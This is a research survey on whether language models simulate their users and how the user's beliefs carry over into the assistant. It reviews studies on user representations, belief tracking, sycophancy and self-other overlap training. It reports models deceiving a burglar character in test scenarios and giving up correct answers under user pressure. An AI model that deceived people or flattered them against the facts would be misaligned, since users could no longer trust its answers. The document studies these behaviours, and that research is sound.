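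The most specific mechanism for carry-over in the post is a single representation that serves both as the user's goal and as the goal the assistant works towards. If the network has one, the assistant adopts the user's goal as soon as the network identifies it. A third commenter gave a simpler description, in which the model overestimates how much it can infer about the user. Both descriptions fit assistants that charge ahead on a wrong guess. They differ when the assistant has understood the user's aim correctly and has good reason to refuse, because a shared representation still pushes it towards helping and overconfidence does not.

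Lopez's last argument is about ignorance. Suppose a model is writing as an ordinary person who is asked an obscure question. The network may contain the answer, but the person probably wouldn't know it, so the accurate prediction is "I don't know". If developers penalise that reply and reward the right answer, the model learns that its character knows whatever the network contains. Lopez thinks it also learns, more generally, that the boundaries between minds are porous. Lopez acknowledges that developers now commonly train models to admit ignorance, but calls this a surface patch.

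The general lesson doesn't follow, because the model could equally learn that the assistant character in particular is very well informed, which is true. An assistant that has the network's knowledge also need not share the user's views.

Lopez adds in the comments that assistants normally respond as if they had no access to the user's thoughts, which makes the view hard to refute by talking to an assistant. But Lopez sees a sign of the leak in users who come to believe that they and a chatbot are one being.

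### A boundary made of labels and positions

The evidence is firmer that models can confuse their own states with another's. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of a model different instructions for choosing a delivery service. One copy had to favour speed and the other a different quality, such as reliability. As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which its attention uses later. Xu let the second copy's attention read the first copy's cache alongside its own.

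The second copy could then state a surcharge that only its partner's instructions mentioned. When Xu asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, it named its partner's in 49.3% of answers with Qwen3-4B and 49.1% with Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models. It never did so without the link. It barely helped to rewrite the partner's instructions so that they stated explicitly whose they were. When Xu doubled the weight on the partner's cache, one copy that had picked a plan for its reliability later said it had picked a different plan because speed mattered most to it.

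In that arrangement, the two caches occupied the same positions in the text. When Xu moved the partner's cache to just before the receiver's, the error rate fell to 5.0% in Qwen, but only to 43.4% in Llama. Xu also had the partner write an ordinary text message instead. When the partner signed the message, neither model ever mistook the partner's priority for its own. When the message was unsigned, Qwen made that mistake in 14.6% of answers and Llama in none.

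An ordinary chat is much more like the signed message, because markers show who wrote each turn. Xu's results therefore support the claim that models learn to use cues such as labels and positions to tell speakers apart, and can fail badly without them. They also suggest that the cues work well when present, at least for a plainly stated assignment. But a mood or opinion that the model infers may have no such label.

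### Whether a network can simulate a person

Under the definition of mental simulation given earlier, the predictor's state must resemble the other person's and must come from reusing the same type of mechanism. Applied literally, this definition means a chat model cannot simulate its user, because brains and computer chips are different types of mechanism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, both can carry out the same process, such as parsing a sentence, but that is not enough to meet the definition.

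It is more useful to compare two states of the same network. Let M be the network's state when the assistant itself relies on a belief or pursues an aim, and let M* be its state when it represents the user as having that belief or aim. M* simulates M if the two are alike in content and in what they do, and if the same mechanism produces both the assistant's own beliefs and decisions and the ones it attributes to the user. This version drops the comparison with the human brain but keeps the question that matters for carry-over, which is whether the user's states pass through the mechanism that determines what the assistant says and does.

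One part of the definition still fits language models awkwardly. People use their decision-making mechanism to decide for themselves, and reuse it to simulate others. A language model first learns to predict other people, and developers later adapt it to speak as the assistant. If either activity counts as reuse, it is speaking as the assistant.

Simulation theorists claim that people reuse a particular mechanism to predict others. Using the same brain is not enough, because people also use it for theorizing. Likewise, a language model processes all text with the same weights, whether or not it simulates its user. For a language model, the corresponding claim is that some identifiable part of the network determines what the assistant asserts or chooses, and that this part does the same job when the network predicts the user. Disabling it should impair both the assistant's choices and the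 predictions of the user, and leave most other abilities intact. This claim could easily be false, because separate parts might handle the two speakers, or one part might apply general knowledge about people to whoever is speaking.

Using one concept for both speakers is also not enough to show that the network simulates the user. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that one pattern of activations tracks desperation first in an executive's emails and then in the assistant's own response. This finding is compatible with both simulation theory and theory-theory, because theory-theorists also expect people to apply a single concept of desperation to themselves and to others.

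Dennett's example of imitating a suspension bridge poses a harder problem. A person can imitate a friend without a theory because the two are alike, but she needs some physics to imitate a bridge. Shanahan and colleagues stress how little a language model resembles a person. It has no body, and it learned language by predicting text rather than by growing up among people who share its world. If people are as unlike the model as bridges are unlike people, it has to simulate them from stored knowledge, and its weights contain a great deal of that. In that case, the model may be more like Rosanna, the reasoner who calculates her mental picture of a banana.

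Defenders can reply that training makes the network more like people in the relevant respect. To predict what someone will write, it has to work out her words from her beliefs and aims, and the most efficient way to do that may be to reason as she does. This is most plausible for the rational steps from one thought to another, which Heal assigned to simulation, and less plausible for the effects of hunger or fatigue.

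Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, built a small system that predicts another agent by adapting itself. They trained a network to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid, then had it watch a second agent heading for a particular edge and work out what that agent was doing. The network started from the weights it had learned for its own game and was penalized for departing from them. Gordon's predictor similarly changes her own inputs only where her predictions fail. The network learned to imitate the second agent despite a decoy moving at random. But the two agents had similar structures, and Kuhn and colleagues have not tested what happens as they become less alike.

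The objection from unlikeness is mainly about how accurately an assistant can simulate its user, but carry-over doesn't depend on accuracy. If the assistant makes decisions using the same mechanisms it uses to simulate the user, an inaccurate simulation could influence its decisions as much as an accurate one.

### Overlap as a route to honesty

Some researchers want more overlap between self and other because they think it would make AI systems safer. Kuhn and colleagues hope eventually to combine a system's own way of choosing actions with the one it infers for others, so that it would in a sense care about them. Lopez finds an AI that believes it is one with its user less frightening in some ways, since it is unlikely to oppose the user. But Lopez also warns that such an AI could easily manipulate the user by changing how they see themselves.

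The most developed proposal is self-other overlap training. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from research on empathy. In that research, the brain's responses to one's own distress and to someone else's overlap more than usual in people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, and less than usual in people with psychopathic traits. Carauleanu and colleagues reasoned that deception should be harder for a model that processes itself and others in similar ways.

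They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model has the goal of stealing some item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob has the goal and the model must suggest a room to him. They ran the model on both prompts and recorded the activations from an attention component at one chosen layer. Training then reduced the average squared difference between them:

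L = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here s₁, …, sₙ are the activations for the prompt about the model itself and o₁, …, oₙ are those for the prompt about Bob. The loss contains no reward for an honest answer.

In the main test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. Both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. When Bob asks where it is, the answer counts as deceptive if the model directs him to a room with a cheap object. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model five times and tested each result on 250 versions of the story, with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training. They also tried two new stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which the untrained models deceived Bob at least 98.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

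| Model | Main test, before | Main test, told to be honest | Main test, after training | Treasure hunt, after training | Escape room, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The two larger models also became honest in the new stories, but the smallest hardly changed in the treasure hunt. The larger models lost a little general ability, with scores on the benchmark MT-Bench falling from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5. All three could still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own. When Bob had seen an object in a different place from the model, they correctly identified where he thought it was in at least 95% of cases on average.

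Carauleanu and colleagues also trained agents in a simple game where one could lure another into a trap. Agents with an incentive to deceive showed less overlap than honest ones, and overlap training made them behave much like the honest ones.

The language models may not have learned honesty. A model with the goal of getting the expensive object would direct itself to the room where it is. If training makes the model treat Bob's request like its own, it will direct Bob there too. It may therefore have learned to name the room with the expensive object no matter who is asking or why. A test in which Bob wants the cheap object would help distinguish this from honesty.

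The measurements raise doubts as well. For Gemma, the researchers' first measure of overlap, taken across the whole network, showed no change. They found a reduction only after switching to a different set of layers. The abstract on the NeurIPS conference website gives different figures for Mistral, a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the rate before training may depend heavily on the details of the test. Kuhn and colleagues call the method "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it works only if researchers correctly identify which activations represent the self and which represent the other.

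A more basic objection is that a helpful assistant needs to distinguish itself from its user, and the training erodes that distinction. If a user wants coffee, a robot should fetch one for her, not for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tried to limit the damage by training on a single layer and a narrow set of prompts, and they suggest adding a loss term to preserve the model's abilities. But a sufficiently capable system would still notice that it is not its user, and might then correct for the training.

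Empathy in people also depends on the distinction between self and other. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), de Vignemont and Singer defined empathy in 2006 as a feeling that matches another person's, arises from observing that person, and is recognized as coming from them. Without that recognition, it is only emotional contagion.

### Whether overlap would increase sycophancy

The effect of overlap training on sycophancy probably depends on what researchers make overlap. The burglar prompts increase the overlap between what the model would tell itself and what it would tell someone else. An assistant that tries to please the user by agreeing with a claim it represents as false is telling her something it would not tell itself, so this kind of overlap should make it less sycophantic.

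*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) slightly supports this. It compares the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B most strongly associated with sycophancy and with lying. Of the top 100 for each, 41 were the same, about 269 times as many as expected by chance. If the two rely on the same features, training that reduces one might reduce the other. However, lying also shared 32 of its top 100 features with the harmless task of judging whether film reviews were positive, so many of the shared features may simply be for evaluating statements.

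For future work, Carauleanu and colleagues suggest using the labels "assistant" and "user" as the self and the other, and increasing the overlap between how the model processes its own preferences and how it processes the user's. Suppose the network came to represent "she thinks her business plan is excellent" in much the same way as "her business plan is excellent". We would then expect the assistant to praise the plan, and its developers would have induced this carry-over deliberately. Carauleanu and colleagues accept that the approach would need careful balancing, because some tasks require the model to distinguish itself from the user.

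Carauleanu and colleagues did not test for sycophancy, and nobody else appears to have measured it before and after overlap training. Doing so would take little compute, since they trained all three language models five times each in about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor. Researchers could train one copy of a model on pairs like the burglar prompts and another on pairs that match the user's opinions with the assistant's, then count how often each copy endorses a user's false claims.

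## The rival explanations: a separate description of the user, trained agreement, and cues in the conversation

An assistant could seem to adopt its user's goals and dispositions without doing so. The model may keep a description of the user separate from itself and act on that description, as in theory-theory. Its training may have taught it to agree with people, regardless of what it represents about them. Or it may treat the conversation as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, and write accordingly. These explanations are compatible, and different behaviours may have different causes.

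### A description that researchers can read and edit

According to the separate-description account, a model stores facts about the user and combines them with what it has learned about people in general. If it infers that the user is eight years old, it chooses shorter words but doesn't become childish itself.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a separate description of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open chat model. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and trained probes to predict the user's attribute from the activations at the last word of that sentence. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were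 right 94% to 98% of the time.

The researchers then steered the model to see whether it used this information. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute and had GPT-4 judge which of two steered answers suited, say, a teenager and which an older adult. GPT-4 matched the answers correctly in 93% to 100% of cases when the researchers used the better of their two sets of directions. In one of the odder results, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low. They built these controls into TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows people what the chatbot has inferred about them and lets them change it.

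The user model caused the false answer about flights, but this isn't carry-over, because the answer doesn't bring the assistant closer to anything the user believes or wants.

The probes' high accuracy doesn't by itself establish that a model represents its user, because the text alone can support the same predictions. A user who mentions her grandchildren, for example, is probably not a teenager, and a classifier that sees only her words can predict that. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that researchers should compare every probe with a floor set by what simple features of the text already predict. Garg re-examined four well-known claims based on probes, including the claim that models represent their users' demographics, and found that some hold up while the text itself largely explains others. The steering results are separate evidence, since they test whether the model uses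 the information.

Later researchers have relied more on models' subsequent behaviour. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Because a model may be wrong about its user, they compared the decoder's answers with the model's "revealed beliefs", such as which country it assumes when asked where to renew a driving licence. In real conversations, the decoder's answers matched the gender assumed in Llama-3.1-8B's later replies 73% of the time, and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. Asking Llama directly gave the actual gender 56% of the time.

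In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate a model's whole description of the user. For about 58,000 conversations and prompts, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then learned a map A that compresses the model's activations h into 128 numbers, v = Ah, and a map B that adds Bv to the activations of a second copy of the model. They trained both maps to bring the second copy's answers closer to the original's. The second copy saw the questions but not the conversation, so v had to contain the description of the user.

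In Llama-3.1-8B, editing v changed 78% of the model's answers about the chosen attribute. An edit of the same size to the ordinary activations changed 21%, and a random edit changed 13%. The advantage was smaller in the other two models that Holmov and colleagues tested. Editing the user's apparent intent also changed how often the model refused harmful requests. But the edits in Llama also changed 37% of its answers about *other* attributes, so the description does not keep attributes fully separate. Probes trained on users who state a trait outright did poorly on ordinary conversations, which is a reason for caution about experiments in which the user states who she is.

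Other methods that translate activations into words have also revealed user traits, both in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) and in work by Anthropic's researchers on three Claude models in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Larger models clearly act on such traits. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models tasks unrelated to the user, under 280 user identities. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by 5 percentage points. The model was also less suspicious of her borderline requests. Both changes are easy to understand if the model has information about its user and acts on it, and neither looks like the assistant taking on her outlook.

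None of this refutes the simulation view. A simulator also needs a description of the user, such as that she is a beginner, before it can simulate her. And age, gender and income are not states of mind, so even simulation theorists would expect them to be inferred from general knowledge rather than simulated.

### How a model looks up a character's belief

Beliefs that differ from reality, or that only one character holds, are a harder case for the separate-description account. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how models handle such beliefs in very simple stories. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

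In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at each character's and object's name contain an "ordering ID", which records whether it is the first or second of its kind. Carla is character 2 and the cup is object 2.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at the word "coffee" contain copies of Carla's ID and the cup's ID, along with the coffee's own ID, drink 2.
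3. When the question comes, the model copies the IDs of the character and object in question to the last token. Attention finds the earlier word that has the same pair of IDs and brings back its drink ID.
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token carries "drink 2" but not yet "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, a second search uses the drink ID to fetch the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where one copy of a number stays with the coat and the other goes with the customer.

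The researchers tested this account by copying activations from one story into another. In one test, the answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The other story had different drinks and introduced the characters in the opposite order, and its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the last token's activations from the other story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original. So the activations in those layers encode the position of the drink to retrieve, not its name.

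Another lookback handles sentences about who can see whom. If Carla cannot see Bob, the model answers that her belief about his bottle is unknown. If the story includes a sentence stating that she can, the model marks that sentence and later uses the mark to account for Bob's actions in its answer about Carla.

This looks more like retrieving a record of Carla's beliefs than simulating her. The belief stays labeled with its owner, and the model retrieves it only when a question calls for it, which ought to make it easy to quarantine from the model's own beliefs. But the stories don't require reasoning from beliefs and desires to a decision, which is the step where simulation theorists say people reuse their own minds. A simulator could use lookbacks to find out what Carla believes and then pretend to believe it.

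The characters in these stories also aren't talking to the model, but *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) describes a small experiment with simulated users who are. It used 121 claims that people often get wrong, such as whether honey goes bad, and simulated users who believed the claim, disbelieved it or were unsure. After several turns on another subject, the user returned to the claim with a neutral question. Probes on Qwen3-8B identified the user's belief correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a classifier given only the text. Other probes identified whether the claim was true.

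Blocking attention to the user's first message cut accuracy for the user's belief to 38–40%, close to chance, while accuracy for the truth stayed above 80%. The model therefore seems to retrieve the user's belief when needed and to represent it separately from the facts. But steering along the direction for the user's belief had no reliable effect on the replies, so it is unclear whether the model uses what the probes found.

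### Whether GPT-4o had a theory at all

Theory-theory requires general knowledge of how beliefs and desires lead to action, not just a record of who believes what. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o lacked this knowledge. They looked for three marks of a theory: that it combines beliefs and desires systematically, that it applies to new situations, and that its predictions fit its explanations.

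In their first task, Muchovej and colleagues described a man called Jason standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what is in each one, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. They gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations, asked which container Jason would open, and compared its answers with those of several rule-based models. GPT-4o agreed best with the model that took account of beliefs, desires and effort together. The test was fairly easy, since that model chose the nearby box in 85% of cases, but GPT-4o did better than a rule that always chose the box.

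The second task has the same structure but is set at a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. If GPT-4o were applying one theory to both tasks, its answers to matching questions should have matched, but the correlation between its predictions was only 0.48. Muchovej and colleagues also gave it the character's choice and asked it to infer the character's beliefs and desires. Across the two tasks, its inferences about beliefs had a correlation of 0.78, but those about desires had a correlation of only 0.18.

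Muchovej and colleagues then checked for consistency within each task. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that walk when given the dislike. GPT-4o was not reliably consistent in this way. They conclude that it was good at social tasks without having a single causal model of minds.

That is a serious objection to the separate-description account, but the second task may exaggerate the problem. If Jason dislikes oranges, he can still take an apple from a box that holds both, but he has to sit through all of a film that mixes action and romance. Waiting another 85 minutes is also a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. Some of the differences in GPT-4o's answers may therefore have been sensible. Muchovej and colleagues compared its answers with rules and with each other, but not with those of people who had done both tasks.

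The results don't clearly favour simulation either. A simulator can easily predict behaviour by running its own decision-making forwards, but to explain behaviour it has to guess at mental states and try them out, so a mismatch between prediction and explanation would be unsurprising. Poor transfer between the tasks is harder to explain by simulation, unless GPT-4o's own choices would have differed in the same way. The model may instead have relied on many narrow patterns, each suited to one kind of situation.

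Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024, and took its answers from next-token probabilities. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which could help them keep their predictions and explanations consistent. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to fail as well, but that was a guess about models that are now several generations old.

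### Training that rewards agreement

According to the trained-agreement account, people tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained to earn high ratings learns to agree. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a theory of minds or to simulate one. The best-known evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in the leading assistants of the time. They also found that human raters often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer, as did preference models, which developers train to predict human ratings.

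*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when such training makes matters worse. Developers usually reward high ratings but penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result of that training is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false claim in 40 answers out of 100, and the exponential factor is twice as large for those answers as for the rest. The trained model will endorse the claim in 80 answers out of 140, or 57%. Agreement grows only if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highly rewarded ones, and how far it gets depends on how common it was at the start.

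Researchers have long disagreed about how common sycophancy is in base models, which have been through only the first phase of training, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that training on human ratings neither increased this tendency nor removed it. Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, though further training did increase it. But when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023, they showed little or no sycophancy.

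Yao and colleagues think that part of the disagreement comes from measuring two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at successive stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. They define a model's lead as log p₀(a) − log p₀(x), where p₀(a) is the model's initial probability for its own answer and p₀(x) is its initial probability for a wrong answer that someone is about to suggest. The "push" of the suggestion is how much it reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Post-training made the leads between 2 and 20 times larger, so a post-trained model may change its answer less often than its base model even when the push is the same.

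When the suggestion came before the question, it pushed every base model towards the suggested answer. But when the researchers let the model answer first and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave way more often than its base. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. Several switched almost as readily when they had been nearly certain of their answer. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up the answers it was surest of less readily.

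Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, investigated which part of post-training is responsible for sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, first after training on example conversations and again after training on preferences between pairs of answers. After the first stage, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after the second. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

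This counts against the usual explanation, that human ratings are the main cause, but much of the trained-agreement account could still be true. Many of the example conversations came from commercial models whose developers had trained them on human preferences, so the new models may have learned to agree by imitation. Yang and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They also found that the answers preference training favours lie further along an internal "sycophancy" direction than the answers it discourages, as the trained-agreement account predicts.

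The two studies conflict on one point. In Yang and colleagues' test with factual questions, base models abandoned correct answers under pressure 59% to 78% of the time, whereas in Yao and colleagues' test, base models mostly kept their answers. Yang and colleagues applied a different kind of pressure, a series of rebuttals that included arguments and citations. Base models are also bad at holding conversations, which makes their replies hard to score.

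Approval training cannot explain why base models, which have not had it, move towards a claim in the prompt, even if it explains agreement in conversations. Simulating the user might explain this, but so might ordinary text prediction. An answer stated just before a question is often correct, and in a document without speaker labels, the person who writes "I think the answer is B" may also be the one who fills in the answer.

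### An underspecified character

In the 2025 essay *the void*, nostalgebraist offered another explanation of how assistants behave. A base model continues a text partly by inferring who is writing it. This works well when the writer is a doctor or a sulky teenager, because the training text includes many of both. But when researchers at Anthropic wrote sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant in 2021, no such assistant existed. The dialogues showed how the character should behave but left out almost everything else, including what it wanted and why. A model had to infer the rest from whatever clues it had, such as science fiction and the conversation so far.

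Anthropic's persona selection model is a general account of training based on a similar idea. The network first learns to write as many characters, and post-training then favours those who would give the replies developers reward. For example, training a model to slip security flaws into code can make it malicious in other ways, since a malicious character is more likely to write such code. If the training prompts ask for flawed code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider change mostly disappears.

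The same reasoning applies within a conversation, much as Shanahan and colleagues described. Let c stand for each character that the assistant might be:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ_c P(c | conversation) · P(reply | c, conversation)

Post-training makes the model likely to play only a fairly narrow range of characters, but the conversation can still change how likely each one is. If a user asks for a horoscope, the assistant may write as though astrology works, because characters who cast horoscopes usually write that way.

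On this account, the assistant's responses should often complement the user's emotional state rather than match it. The assistant may soothe a frightened user and grovel to an angry one. If the user's state were carrying over into the assistant's own, its replies would be more likely to sound frightened or angry.

Consistent with this account, Yang and colleagues found that the training datasets that scored highest along their sycophancy direction tended to involve personas, named individuals and words like "glad" and "fun", while dry, factual datasets scored lowest. Perhaps models learn agreement as one trait of a warm character. Yao and colleagues also cite a finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that a sycophancy direction appears very early in one model's pretraining and survives post-training. We would expect this if post-training selects from traits the model already has. Both findings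 are only suggestive. The top-scoring datasets in the first, for example, might score highly just because their text is friendly.

Some cues may work without involving a character. Yao and colleagues included the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't recommend any answer. It still made B more likely, and its effect was between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. An experimenter who overlooked this would attribute much of the effect of mentioning B to the professor's belief.

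The character account can explain almost anything, which is a weakness. Whether the assistant agrees or refuses, a defender of the account can say that the conversation called for a character, agreeable or principled, who would respond that way. The account also doesn't explain how the network works out what a character thinks, which the network could do by simulation.

### Where the predictions differ

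The table shows what each account most naturally predicts about the assistant's own opinions.

| Change to the conversation | Simulation | Separate description | Trained agreement | Underspecified character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim comes from a third party, not the user | Still moves towards the claim, if the model represents that person's belief as fully | Moves only as far as the source is credible | Moves much less, because the third party gives no approval | Depends on what the claim suggests about the assistant's role |
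| User and assistant are more alike | More carry-over, because less marks whose state is whose | A more accurate picture of the user, but no carry-over | No difference | More alike in opinion, if likeness suggests that they share a role |
| The model first imagines being the user | More carry-over | Better-tailored replies, but no carry-over | No difference, unless the request signals a wish for sympathy | More agreement, if the exercise suggests a sympathetic assistant |
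| The user leaves and someone else takes over | Carry-over fades, unless the model has lost track of whose state it was | No lasting effect | Agrees with the new user instead | The shift lasts while the old conversation remains in view |

Yao and colleagues' experiment bears on the third-party comparison and raises problems for all of the accounts. They measured influence in logits, the units of log-odds. In the base models, a professor's claim and the user's own opinion each had about one logit more influence than a bare mention. Post-training raised both figures to between two and four logits in three of the families, but left them roughly unchanged in the models built on Llama-3.1. Since third parties have a clear influence, a wish to please the user cannot be the whole explanation.

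A stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time" swayed the base models about as much as a bare mention did. That suits the separate-description account, because the stranger's belief is as clear as the professor's and only his credibility differs. But when the user and the professor both insisted, the user generally had more influence, which credibility does not explain. Approval training does not explain it either, because most base models show the same order.

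Making the user more like the assistant would help to distinguish simulation from trained agreement, provided that the similarity did not also make her seem better informed. A negative result would be only weak evidence against simulation, since people do not reliably shift more towards those who resemble them. Asking the model to imagine the user adds words to the conversation, and those words may themselves cause a shift. Researchers would need a comparison in which the model copies out an equally long account of her views without having to imagine anything.

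Replacing the user is a better test of trained agreement. If the assistant drops the first user's opinion and adopts the second's, it is probably trying to please whoever is present. If it keeps the first user's opinion, either the conversation has determined what sort of character the assistant is or quarantine has failed, and we can't tell which from the transcript alone.

To separate those two possibilities, researchers would have to change the represented belief inside the network without changing the text, so that the cues to the assistant's character stay the same. Editing the *user's* belief would not be decisive, because an assistant trained to please her might adjust to what she now seems to think. A better test would be to edit the belief of an unreliable bystander, whom the assistant has no reason to flatter or trust. Only the simulation view predicts that the assistant's own answer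 would still move towards his belief.

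## Whether one mechanism serves both speakers, and how they are kept apart

If the network simulates its user, the same part of it should both infer what the user thinks and determine what the assistant says. Researchers have looked for such shared parts mainly by using stories about false beliefs and conversations where the speakers have different emotions.

### Putting the model in the character's place

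*Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind* (Aoki and Kawahara, 2025) is the most direct attempt. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. The model has to choose whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct got 198 of 200 such questions right, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got 196.

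If a model simulates Noor by treating her situation as its own, its activations for her story should contain something like the activations it would have in her place. To find those activations, Aoki and Kawahara rewrote each story so that the model was the barista ("You grab a milk pitcher") and deleted the two sentences about events that Noor missed. They also wrote a version in which the model, as the barista, sees the swap.

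They then recorded the activations at the last token before the answer. Let x be the activations for the story about Noor, y those for the version in which the model takes her place and knows only what she knows, and ỹ those for the version in which it sees the swap. On about 158 stories, they fitted a matrix W that turns x into y as accurately as possible, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term keeps the entries of W small. The matrix is meant to model the step of putting oneself in Noor's shoes.

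A good fit would show only that the two sets of activations are related, so the researchers tested whether the model uses what W picks out. For each of the 40 or so remaining stories, they replaced the original activations x₀ with

x̃ = argminₓ { ‖Wx − ỹ‖² + α‖x − x₀‖² } = (WᵀW + αI)⁻¹(Wᵀỹ + αx₀)

They looked for activations that W would turn into something like "I saw the swap", with α setting how close these had to stay to the originals. If the model answers questions about Noor using its own imagined perspective, its answer should change from oat milk to almond milk.

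Any large change to the activations might flip some answers, so Aoki and Kawahara ran a control in which they aimed for y instead of ỹ. That should not change the answer, because in both cases the barista missed the swap. They measured success as the share of answers that flipped in the main test minus the share that flipped in the control, so a perfect score would be 1. The highest score was 0.23 in Llama and 0.20 in Qwen, both at layer 75 of 80. They conclude that simulation theory may partially explain how these models work out beliefs.

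### Perspective taking, or only the answer

An effect of 0.23 is about nine stories out of 40, and it is the largest among 176 combinations of layer and α. Some other combinations had negative effects, as low as −0.10 in Llama and −0.12 in Qwen, so the peaks are probably partly due to luck. But most of the values in Llama's later layers are positive, which suggests the effect there is not just noise.

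The control also has a weakness. Rearranging the formula gives the size of the change that the researchers made to the activations:

x̃ − x₀ = (WᵀW + αI)⁻¹Wᵀ(ỹ − Wx₀)

The change depends on the gap between the target and Wx₀. W was fitted to bring Wx₀ close to y, so the gap is probably smaller in the control than in the main test. With only two possible answers, a bigger change could flip more answers even if it carried no information about what the barista saw. A fairer control would push the activations as far as the main test does, but in an irrelevant direction.

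Even if the effect is real, it may not involve perspective taking. The activations come from the last token before the answer, when the network has finished most of its computation. In the lookback experiments on a similar Llama model, the word for the answer had reached the last token by layer 56. So at layer 75, the activations probably contain "oat milk" for both Noor's story and the rewritten version, and "almond milk" for the version in which the barista sees the swap. A matrix that picked out the upcoming answer would pass the test. Aoki and Kawahara averaged the rewritten versions over both orders of the options, which removes the letter of the answer but not its content. Llama also showed an effect of 0.18 at layer 45, before the word would have arrived, but the last token may already carry a pointer to it by then.

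A model that inferred Noor's belief from general knowledge would reach the same answer as one that simulated her, and so would have similar activations. To distinguish the two, researchers could delete the events Noor missed but keep the story in the third person. If a matrix fitted to that version flipped just as many answers, then putting the model in the barista's role would have contributed nothing.

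### The same emotions for whoever is speaking

The evidence that both speakers share one mechanism is better for emotions. In the study described earlier, researchers at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get one direction per emotion. They could then measure how strongly "afraid" or "calm" was active at any token in a conversation.

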